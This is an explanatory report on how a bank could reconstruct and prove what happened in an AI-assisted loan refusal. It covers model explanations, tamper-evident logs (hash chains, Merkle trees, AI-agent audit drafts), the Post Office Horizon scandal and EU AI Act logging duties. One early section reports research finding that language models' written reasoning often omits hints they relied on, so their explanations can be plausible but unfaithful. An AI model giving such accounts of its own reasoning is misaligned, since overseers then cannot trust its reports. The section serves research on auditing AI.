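If the supplier no longer has the old scoring program, the bank can look at similar cases instead. Suppose it finds 200 applicants from the same month with incomes near 3,100 and similar debts, and 190 of them scored below 0.10. The refused applicant would then probably have been approved automatically too. This is weaker evidence than the actual score, but it may be enough for the bank to reverse the refusal.

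### A model's stated reasons

Asking the language model why it returned 1,300 is not a reliable substitute for this work, because its explanation may be plausible without describing what happened inside the model. The model might output that 1,300 was the amount left after deductions, but it generates this explanation as new text, in the same way as it generated the income.

Reasoning that the model wrote before its answer is somewhat better evidence, because it could have influenced the answer. But *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the written reasoning can fit the answer perfectly even when the model took the answer directly from the prompt.

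Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which models trained to reason step by step acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Such models still describe their reasoning more faithfully than models without this training. A model can often use a hint without writing out its reasoning, so the 20% figure does not apply to every kind of explanation.

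The bank should keep any stated reasons, labelled as the model's output. They are a reliable record of what the model wrote, which matters if the handler read it, and they can suggest what to test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement did not affect it. For the payslip, the bank could remove the deductions from a copy and run the extraction several times on each version. If the model returns 1,300 equally often with and without the deductions, they were probably not the reason.

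## Showing that the record was not altered

The bank and the contractor control their own logs, and after a complaint either may have a reason to change them. An investigator who finds the figure 1,300 in the bank's file therefore cannot assume that the language model returned it. A log is *tamper-evident* if outsiders who check it can detect a later change, even if they could not have prevented it.

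### Seven ways to falsify a log

| Threat | Example in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Editing | The contractor changes "payslip not opened" to "payslip opened" |
| Deleting | The bank removes the note "recommend decline" from the middle of the log |
| Reordering | The contractor moves the refusal ahead of a notice that a second payslip had arrived |
| Cutting off the end | An employee rechecks the payslip after the refusal and finds the error, and the bank removes that last entry |
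| Backdating | The handler writes a reason after the complaint and gives it the time of the refusal |
| Showing different versions | The bank shows a regulator one log and the applicant's lawyer another |
| Never recording | The contractor's software makes no entry when a payslip stays closed |

An outside attacker could do most of this, but insiders are harder to stop because the company that keeps the log also runs the software that writes it.

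### The hash chain

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Hashing every entry separately would not show that an entry is missing or has moved. A *hash chain* solves this by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

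```
hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, hash of entry n-1)
```

Here are three entries from the loan, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

```
    Entry                    Previous hash    Own hash
1   income read as 1,300     0000             8f3a
2   payslip not opened       8f3a             c07d
3   application declined     c07d             51be
```

Suppose the contractor changes the second entry after the complaint:

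```
1   income read as 1,300     0000             8f3a
2   payslip opened           8f3a             2e94
3   application declined     c07d             51be    <- should be 2e94
```

The third entry still contains the old hash, so the link is broken. Deleting the second entry or swapping it with the third would also break a link, but deleting the third would not, because the first two form a valid chain by themselves.

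The contractor can also repair the break. It recomputes the third entry's hash with `2e94` as the previous hash and gets, say, `a6d1`, so every link matches again. The calculation needs no password, and a computer can redo a million entries in seconds. The chain now ends in `a6d1` instead of `51be`, but only somebody who kept the old value can detect the change.

The audit-trail library by Ojewale and colleagues uses a chain like this. They write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but replaying alone cannot confirm this, because a chain that has been fully recomputed or is missing its end still passes. They also suggest anchoring the log with outside services, which would make these changes much easier to detect.

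### Signatures and outside timestamps

To add a *digital signature*, the contractor signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key cannot sign a rewritten chain, but the contractor can. The signature becomes useful against the contractor once somebody else has a copy. If the bank holds a signed `51be` for the third entry and the contractor later produces `a6d1`, the contractor has to explain the difference.

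A *time-stamping authority* is an outside service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. It never receives the entries themselves. The latest hash depends on everything before it, so each hourly timestamp protects the whole log up to that point. The contractor then has at most an hour to rewrite a new entry unnoticed.

A timestamp shows only that an entry existed by a certain time. If the handler's reason is dated Tuesday at 09:30:20 but the first timestamp covering it is from Friday, nothing outside the log supports the earlier time. The contractor could also obtain timestamps for two different chains, because the authority does not check what the hashes represent.

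### Keys that the computer erases

In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described how to protect old entries on a computer that an attacker may later take over:

1. The computer creates a secret starting key and gives a copy to a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For each new entry, it uses the current key to calculate a code over the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can produce this code without the key.
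3. It hashes the key to get the next one, then erases the old key.

Because hashing cannot be run backwards, an intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot work out the key for entry 500. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted computer can calculate every key from the starting one and check the whole log. A properly closed log ends with a special entry, so the trusted computer will also detect if the end is missing.

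Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the break-in, the intruder can make the computer write anything. They add that a careful intruder might leave the old entries alone and continue with innocent-looking new ones. More frequent reports to the trusted computer reduce how much an intruder can falsify.

The method also assumes that the computer erases its keys. This is reasonable for a contractor worried about hackers, but less so for a bank that distrusts the contractor, because the contractor could have kept a copy of the starting key.

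### The Merkle tree

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach, computer scientists at Rice University, assume that the company keeping the log is dishonest. They rely on outsiders to check the log regularly, which is practical only if each check takes little work. Checking a hash chain takes too much work, because a checker needs information about every entry between an old one and the latest hash to connect the two.

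A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, is left:

```
                       root
               /                  \
           H1234                  H5678
          /     \                /     \
       H12       H34          H56       H78
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
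```

Suppose the refusal is entry 3 and the applicant has the root. To show that the refusal is in the log, the contractor sends it with an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The applicant hashes the refusal to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678 to get a root. If this matches the root the applicant has, the refusal is in the log unaltered.

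Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof:

```
entries in the log          2^20 = 1,048,576
inclusion proof             20 hashes x 32 bytes = 640 bytes
all the hashes in a chain   1,048,576 x 32 bytes = about 34 MB
```

If the checker also had to read the entries, at around 1 kB each, the chain would require about 1 GB.

Crosby and Wallach tested their version on a log of 80 million events. A proof for a random event took about 3 KB, compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. One processor core could add 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 if the signing happened elsewhere. According to their slides, the system could handle more than 8,000 audits per second. Even on hardware from 2009, these rates would be ample for a bank's loan applications.

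A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown since an earlier check. Suppose the applicant's old root, H1234, dates from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The contractor sends H5678, and the applicant combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. The two would differ if the contractor had changed any of the first four entries. Proofs for logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes.

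Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to request these proofs. A company that knows nobody will check an entry can change it safely.

### Witnesses and Certificate Transparency

A dishonest contractor could keep two trees and show them to different readers. Each proof would be valid for its own root, so the readers or their auditors would have to compare roots to discover the deception.

Certificate Transparency faces this problem with website certificates, the files that companies called certificate authorities issue so that a browser can check that it has reached the real site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Authorities now submit new certificates to public logs, and major browsers reject most certificates without evidence of this. Google can therefore search the logs for certificates in its name that it never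 requested. Nordberg (2014) points out in *Auditable logs?* that the logs use the kind of Merkle tree that Crosby and Wallach described.

Comparing roots is easier with a *witness*, an independent organisation that remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. If the bank, the regulator and the applicant accept only roots that the same witnesses have signed, the contractor cannot give them different histories without the witnesses' help. Witnesses see only hashes, so a consumer group could act as one without access to any customer's data.

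### SCITT and the proposals for AI agents

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, generalised this approach in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The standard is usually called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Its examples concern software supply chains, but the messages can carry other kinds of statements.

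In the loan case, it could work like this:

1. The contractor signs a statement that the handler declined case LN-48213.
2. An independent *transparency service* checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a *receipt*, which contains a signed inclusion proof.
4. The bank checks the receipt, which it can do offline, and only then sends the refusal letter.

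If the statement is confidential, the contractor can register only its hash. The service must also register its own rules in the log, so that a later reader can find out which checks applied at the time.

Several proposals from 2026 apply such methods to AI agents. They are *Internet-Drafts*, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless renewed. Individuals submitted all the drafts described here, and none is an IETF standard.

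*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash chain with optional signatures and outside timestamps. It specifies exactly how to write each record before hashing it, because the same data with its fields reordered would give a different hash. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs the records and an independent "Evidence Custodian" runs the log. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds remote attestation, which provides evidence about the computing environment that produced a record.

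In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each action and is unusually careful about missing entries. A verifier can compare the end of a chain with a *checkpoint*, a signed statement of what the last entry was at a given time. Without a checkpoint, the verifier must report that it cannot tell whether the end is missing. A mismatch does not prove deletion, because a signing error could also cause it. If somebody withholds both the last entries and the checkpoint that covers them, the verifier will find no mismatch.

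A bank should read the technical details of such a format before adopting it. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft, states that a change to any field is detectable. However, its formula for an entry's hash includes the entry's number, session, type of action, tool, cost and time but leaves out the inputs and outputs. Somebody could change the extracted income from 1,300 to 3,100 and the log would still pass the check. A signature would not reveal the change, because it covers only the hashes.

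These versions of Stone's, Emirdag's, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's drafts had expired by 5 December 2026. Sharif's and Toraman's expire in February 2027.

### What each defence can detect

The table assumes that somebody outside the company carries out the checks.

| Threat | Hash chain | Signed chain | Chain with outside timestamps | Chain with erased keys | Merkle tree with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
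| Editing, deleting or reordering | Only if the falsifier does not recompute the chain | Yes, unless the falsifier has the key | Yes, up to the last timestamp | Yes, for entries before a break-in | Yes, up to the last witnessed root |
| Cutting off the end | No | No | Only if the checker has a later timestamp | Yes, if the trusted computer expects a closing entry | Yes, up to the last witnessed root |
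| Backdating | No | No | Yes, to within the interval between timestamps | Only entries inserted before a break-in | Yes, if the witnesses record the time |
| Showing different versions | Only if readers compare hashes | Only if readers compare hashes | Only if readers compare hashes | Only if readers compare hashes | Yes, if readers rely on the same witnesses |
| Never recording | No | No | No | No | No |

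### False entries and missing events

Every defence in the table would preserve the misread income just as well as the correct one. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, and that registration proves only who produced a statement. Issuers can also choose which statements to register.

Sequence numbers can expose some missing entries, depending on who assigns them and when. If the contractor's software assigns numbers only as it writes entries, an event it never records leaves no gap in the sequence. The bank could instead number each case as it enters the queue. Then, if the contractor returns results for cases 811 and 813, the bank knows to ask about 812.

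Software can also write the record before it acts. For AI systems in high-risk uses, Sharif would require one entry before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message, and a second entry with the result. If the bank's software cannot send a letter without the first entry, every refusal letter it sends will have a record. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) also proposes recording refusals, blocked actions, errors and timeouts. Without such entries, a log cannot show that a safeguard ever stopped an action.

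Handoffs offer a better check, because two companies have a record of the same event. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two computers can link their logs. The bank's computer sends its latest hash and the time to the contractor's computer, which checks that the time is roughly right, writes the hash into its log and sends back its own latest hash. The bank's computer then records that hash. After this, neither company can rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log. The exchange would also have revealed the contractor's fast clock in the earlier example, if the permitted difference had been under 30 seconds.

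The two companies could also exchange a hash of the case file. If the bank's hash covers the note and the payslip, and the contractor's covers only the note, they will know that the payslip got lost on the way. This doesn't work if the companies collude, or if both have the same wrong information, as with the income of 1,300 that both would have recorded.

A company can also give control of the log to someone else. Sharif suggests keeping two copies, one for everyday searches and one that accepts only new entries, with a compliance team or outside auditor in charge of the second. Software would compare the two every hour or every day. Sharif also prefers that a separate component write the records instead of the agent, arguing that the component has no incentive to omit anything. That is too optimistic if the bank owns both the component and the agent. An outside auditor is more independent,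 though the bank may be paying the auditor.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm can result when one side controls the records and the other cannot check them. From 1999 the Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, began to see shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office demanded that they repay the money, and it prosecuted hundreds of them itself. In total, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

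Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Other sub-postmasters lost their businesses, savings or homes. In its first report, in July 2025, the public inquiry concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

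For years, the Post Office denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu employees could insert transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, some of which could look as if the branch had entered them. For several years, the logs of this special access showed when employees logged on and off but not what they did.

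Tamper-evident storage would not have been enough to protect the sub-postmasters. Fujitsu's witnesses told courts that the system calculated checksums, which serve the same purpose as hashes, when it archived Horizon's files and again when it retrieved them. Comparing the checksums can reveal a change to an archived file, but not whether a software fault produced a figure in it or an engineer inserted a transaction before it was archived. The sub-postmasters also needed a record of every remote intervention, including who made it and why, and their own copy of each day's transactions to compare with Fujitsu's.

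English law made the records harder to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission considered this too burdensome, and the rule's repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defence raises such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults.

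The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it. The ministry was mainly concerned with software-generated records, such as Horizon's, and suggested leaving out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. Parliament had already dropped a similar requirement in 1995 for civil cases, which would include a dispute over a loan. The applicant would at least be better placed than the sub-postmasters, because the payslip is independent evidence that the bank's figure is wrong.

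### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

A log that nobody may change can conflict with the GDPR, which requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for their purpose. In some cases people can request deletion earlier. A company may keep the data if, for instance, a law requires it to keep a record or it needs the data for a legal claim. Once no such exception applies, a bank that has logged a payslip, for example, has to delete it.

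The simplest solution is to keep the payslip outside the log and put only its hash inside. The bank can then delete the payslip without breaking the chain. But if the data is predictable, someone can work it out from the hash. For example, they could find an income by hashing every whole number from 0 to 100,000, which takes a fraction of a second, and looking for a match. To prevent this, the bank should add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and later delete that number along with the payslip. Sharif's draft allows companies to keep a plain hash of erased content on the grounds that nobody can reverse it, but that is true only if nobody can guess the content.

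Alternatively, the bank can encrypt each case, build the chain from the encrypted text and later destroy the key. Schneier and Kelsey's design already hashes encrypted entries, so outsiders can check the chain without reading it. However, anyone with the starting key can recreate the key for any entry, so for deletion the bank would need to give each case a separate random key and destroy every copy, including those in backups. If somebody later breaks the encryption, the data becomes readable again.

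Some entries may contain personal data directly. Sharif would replace such an entry with a *tombstone*, which gives the time and reason for the deletion and keeps the old entry's hash so that the chain still connects. The tombstone shows that an entry is missing, but a dishonest company could remove an embarrassing entry and cite privacy law. The bank should therefore also record who requested and who approved each deletion, in a new entry that the chain protects.

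Crosby and Wallach's tree can provide stronger evidence that a deletion followed the rules. Suppose each loan entry includes the date from which the bank may delete it, and each branch of the tree includes the latest of the dates below it. The bank can remove a branch and keep only its hash and date. If that date has passed, a checker knows that the bank deleted none of those entries too early, provided the dates were right.

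### When the cryptography gets old

A loan may run for decades, so the evidence about it may still be needed after the cryptography protecting that evidence has been broken. Schneier and Kelsey named SHA-1 as a suitable hash function in 1998, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest company could use this weakness to prepare two versions of a record, register one and later show the other.

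If a signature method fails, anyone might be able to forge the contractor's signature on a record backdated to 2026. The bank can guard against this by getting a new timestamp that uses a newer method while the old one is still secure. The new timestamp shows that the signature existed before forgery became possible. Replacing a hash function is harder, because the bank needs the original data to calculate new hashes. If it has already deleted the payslip, it can only put a new timestamp on the old hash.

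The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) made this concern more pressing. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

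A bank cannot tell whether the signatures on its logs are at risk unless it knows which algorithms produced them. Stone and Toraman use Ed25519 and Sharif uses ECDSA, both of which are older than the new standards. Toraman's draft accepts only Ed25519, so changing the algorithm would require a new version of the format. SCITT's message format allows for different algorithms.

Without waiting for the names, the bank can add a second signature to its latest root, using one of the newer standards, and request a new timestamp. It can also print the root in a newspaper, as Crosby and Wallach suggest for a public time-stamping service. Even if a forger could imitate an old signature, they could not change the copies that libraries already hold.

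## What the EU AI Act requires to be recorded

Hashes and signatures protect an entry only after somebody has written it. The AI Act of 2024 is the main law that will make companies in the European Union write entries about their AI systems. It requires some systems to log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them to keep those logs for at least six months. For lending, these duties will start on 2 December 2027, a date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. In the loan case, the duties cover the score fairly well but hardly cover the handler's refusal.

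### Which systems and companies the Act covers

The logging duties apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. Some of these are products, such as lifts and medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or safety components of such products. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include choosing job applicants, controlling borders and assessing people's creditworthiness.

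The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. In the loan case, the scoring supplier is the provider of a high-risk system and the bank is its deployer. The contractor fits neither role well. Its handlers use the score on the bank's behalf, so the bank probably remains the deployer, and the contractor has no logging duty of its own.

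It is less clear whether the Act covers the step that went wrong. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area does not count as high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. Copying an income from a payslip into a database field closely fits the preamble's example of such a task, turning unstructured data into structured data. On that reading, nobody has to log the extraction. The provider only has to document why it relied on the exception and register the system in an EU database. An authority could object that the exception is for systems that do not materially influence a decision, and the misread income greatly influenced this one.

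What the bank must log also depends on how it built its software. If it combined the language model, the classifier and the rule into one lending system for its own use, it may be the provider of that system as well as its deployer, and would then have to log the extraction too. If the three are separate programs, the Act may apply only to the classifier. The rule that turned 0.31 into "recommend decline" is not an AI system by itself, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

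### What a log has to be good for

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It does not list the events. Instead, it names three purposes, which VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from a German engineering association, summarises. The logs must help people to:

- identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which somebody has substantially modified it;
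- monitor, as the provider, how the system performs after it has gone on the market;
- monitor, as the deployer, how the system operates in use.

The purposes in Article 12 all concern the system rather than the individual case. To identify risks, the scoring supplier might log incomes far outside the usual range, but it would not log an ordinary income of 1,300 euros. To monitor performance, it might log the average score each month. The bank might track the share of applications sent to handlers, but one extra referral would not stand out. A log could serve all of these purposes without letting anyone look up case LN-48213.

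The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a station with a watchlist. The logs of such a system must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

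No other high-risk system has to log who checked its output. This requirement accompanies Article 14(5), which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. If the system matches a traveller to the wrong person, an investigator can find out who confirmed the match. The log does not have to show what those people looked at, or whether the second already knew the first one's answer.

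### How long the logs last, and who may see them

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The company whose servers run the scoring program, whether the supplier or the bank, will probably hold most of the logs. Either company must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks keep theirs as part of the files financial services law already requires.

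Six months is a short time to keep the log of a loan decision. If the bank refuses an applicant in January 2028 and the applicant complains in August, the log may no longer exist. The bank would then have to argue that six months was long enough for a credit decision, which would be difficult if applicants often complain later than that. But the bank is the first to judge how long is enough, and the log is gone by the time anyone challenges that judgement. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator in 2030 may be able to read how the classifier was supposed to work but not what it did with this applicant's income.

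Authorities can obtain the logs from a provider with a reasoned request. For a bank's lending, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can also request documentation. Under the amended Article 77, they do this through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally and must request the material from the provider or deployer where necessary.

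The European Union has also given its AI Office the power to order a company to retain data and documents, which could keep a log from being deleted after six months. The office supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a model company's own chatbot. National supervisors remain responsible for systems that banks provide for their financial services.

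The applicant has no right to see the logs under the AI Act.

### Oversight duties that leave few records

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

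The handler had the authority to approve the loan. A person who must close 60 cases an hour may well lack the necessary support, and an inspector could raise that. But neither article requires the bank to record how any particular review went. The bank could present a training certificate, a job description and a screen with an "approve" button, and the inspector would have no log showing whether handlers ever open the payslips.

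Article 27 comes closer by requiring banks that use credit scoring to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, and an honest bank would mention the target of 60 cases an hour. But the assessment only describes how the bank plans to conduct reviews, so it doesn't record what happened on Tuesday at 09:29:40.

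A weaker duty already applies to the handler's training. Article 4 requires companies to take measures to support *AI literacy* among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, which would include the contractor's handlers. AI literacy means the skills to use AI with an understanding of its risks. Under wording in force since July 2026, companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

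### Incident reports and the right to an explanation

Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents* to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread incidents.

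A single misread payslip would hardly count, but repeated misreadings by the language model might, if they affected a type of payslip that mostly foreign workers receive and led the bank to discriminate against them. The scoring supplier, as provider of the classifier, could not discover this from its own logs, because its program worked correctly on every figure it received. It would depend on the bank to notice the pattern and report it.

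Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that replaced the faulty version before informing them would break this rule and could make it impossible to rerun the case.

Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision, such as the applicant, ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and data protection law may already do so for scores that count as decisions under the SCHUFA judgment.

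A more detailed explanation would be more useful to the applicant. If the bank answered that a program rated the default risk as high and a reviewer agreed, the applicant would learn almost nothing. If the bank listed income among the main elements of the decision and stated it as 1,300 euros, the applicant would see the mistake at once. Article 86 does not require the bank to log anything, but without a record of that figure the bank could not give the second answer.

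### The delay, and what applies in the meantime

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities in time.

| Provisions | Annex III systems, such as credit scoring | Annex I systems, such as AI in lifts |
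|---|---|---|
| Classification, logging, retention, oversight, supplier agreements (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper | Does not apply |

Articles 73 and 86 are outside the postponed sections, so the Act's general starting date applies to them. Even so, providers probably do not have to report incidents yet. It would be odd to require reports on systems that do not yet have to keep logs. Both articles concern high-risk systems, and almost all of Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is postponed. The transition rule in Article 111 also supports this reading. It exempts high-risk systems that go on the market before the new starting date from the Act's duties in general, not only the postponed ones, unless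 their design changes significantly from that date on.

Article 86 probably does not apply to credit scoring yet. It refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and credit scoring has been on that list since 2024, but it covers only the *high-risk* systems on the list, and the transition rule would still prevent it from applying. This is an inference from the text, because no provision of the amending regulation addresses the point directly. An applicant whom a bank refuses today should therefore base a request for reasons on other laws and add Article 86 only as a further ground.

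### Systems already on the market

The exemption for older systems can apply to systems sold long after 2027. According to the amending regulation's preamble, it covers every unit of a type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market or in service before the starting date. Suppose the scoring supplier sells its program to a first customer in November 2027, and the bank buys the same model in 2029. Neither company then has any logging duty under the Act, and this can continue as long as the design stays the same. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

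An older system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. The original Act's preamble equates such a change with a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to an older system, which never went through such an assessment. If the supplier retrains the classifier every spring on new loan data, it can argue that this is routine and leaves the design unchanged. A regulator might reply that a new model with different weights on income and debts is a different system.

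Some exemption is reasonable, because a company that bought software lawfully should not have to replace it immediately. But an open-ended exemption gives suppliers a reason to rush products out before December 2027 and then avoid improving them. A fixed deadline, like the one for public authorities, would have been better for evidence about individual cases.

### Written agreements with suppliers

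Several companies hold the evidence, so the rule on suppliers may help the bank as much as the rule on logs. Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, such as a large language model.

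If the bank is the provider of one combined lending system, it can use Article 25(4) to ask the language-model company for the exact model version behind each answer, notice before a version is withdrawn, and known error rates on documents such as payslips. The bank would have to argue that it needs these to meet its own duties on logging and accuracy. If the bank is only a deployer, Article 25(4) gives it no such agreement, because the article covers the provider's relations with its suppliers. The article also does not cover the bank's contract with the contractor. That contract determines whether the payslip is sent with the ticket and whether the contractor records what the handler opened.

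A company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general document reader to assess borrowers, becomes the provider. The amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general tools will presumably add this to their terms.

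The European Union has added both duties to the list of breaches that can lead to a fine:

```
large company                  up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide
                               annual turnover, whichever is higher
small or medium-sized company,
or "small mid-cap"             the same two limits, whichever is lower
```

A language-model company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million euros, and a small scoring supplier with a turnover of 40 million euros up to 1.2 million. The new entry covers "providers and operators", but the Act's definition of an operator does not include every seller of a software component, so some suppliers of ordinary tools may not be covered. Fines cannot be imposed until the duties start, which for lending is December 2027.

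### Two draft standards for logging

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard whose draft mentions "decision handoffs". Another European draft, prEN 18229-1, ties traceability to how a system functions. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act's requirements.

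The 24970 draft groups the events that trigger a log entry under three headings.

| Trigger | Examples in the draft | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, a user's request and its outcome | The bank's request for a score and the answer of 0.31 |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, a model whose behaviour drifts over time | Nothing, because 1,300 euros is an ordinary income |
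| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | Probably nothing, because the handler followed the recommendation |

The last row shows a weakness, because a handler who corrected the income would create an entry, but one who agreed without looking might leave no trace in the system's log. An auditor needs records of both to measure how carefully people review.

According to VDE's summary of the draft, entries must record an error's severity, what failed, whether the software tried again and whether anybody escalated the problem. They also contain the time, the component and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. These fields would describe a crash well, but most would be empty for the misreading because it caused no error message.

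CEN recommends a standard date format for timestamps and asks for precision that suits the event. Log entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. The supplier could meet this requirement within its own system, but following the draft would not have corrected the contractor's fast clock. The organisation specifies who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

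The draft's most important sentence for a decision chain requires software to make events traceable to one another, but only if this is "necessary to manage risk", relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A company could use any of these conditions to avoid linking its entries. The scoring supplier could argue that its system's purpose ends with the score, or that it cannot link its entries to a ticket in another company's software. The bank could easily make that link feasible by sending the case number along with the income, but the sentence doesn't require it to.

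Two other provisions are stricter. The provider has to explain and justify in its technical documentation how it chose which events to log, so an inspector can at least challenge an omission. Under prEN 18229-1, the period for keeping logs depends on the harm. If the harm is irreversible, CEN would require the provider to keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute it. A bank can reverse a refusal, but by then the applicant may have lost a flat, which is irreversible. A provider that accepted that this loss counts as irreversible harm would have to keep its logs for longer than six months.

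Neither standard is ready to rely on. In June 2026, Smith reported that 24970 had reached its final draft and that 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, still lists 24970 as a project in its entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The first standard that the European bodies approved for the Act covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. A draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for comments until 7 October 2026. CEN plans it for the same series as the logging draft, 18229-1.

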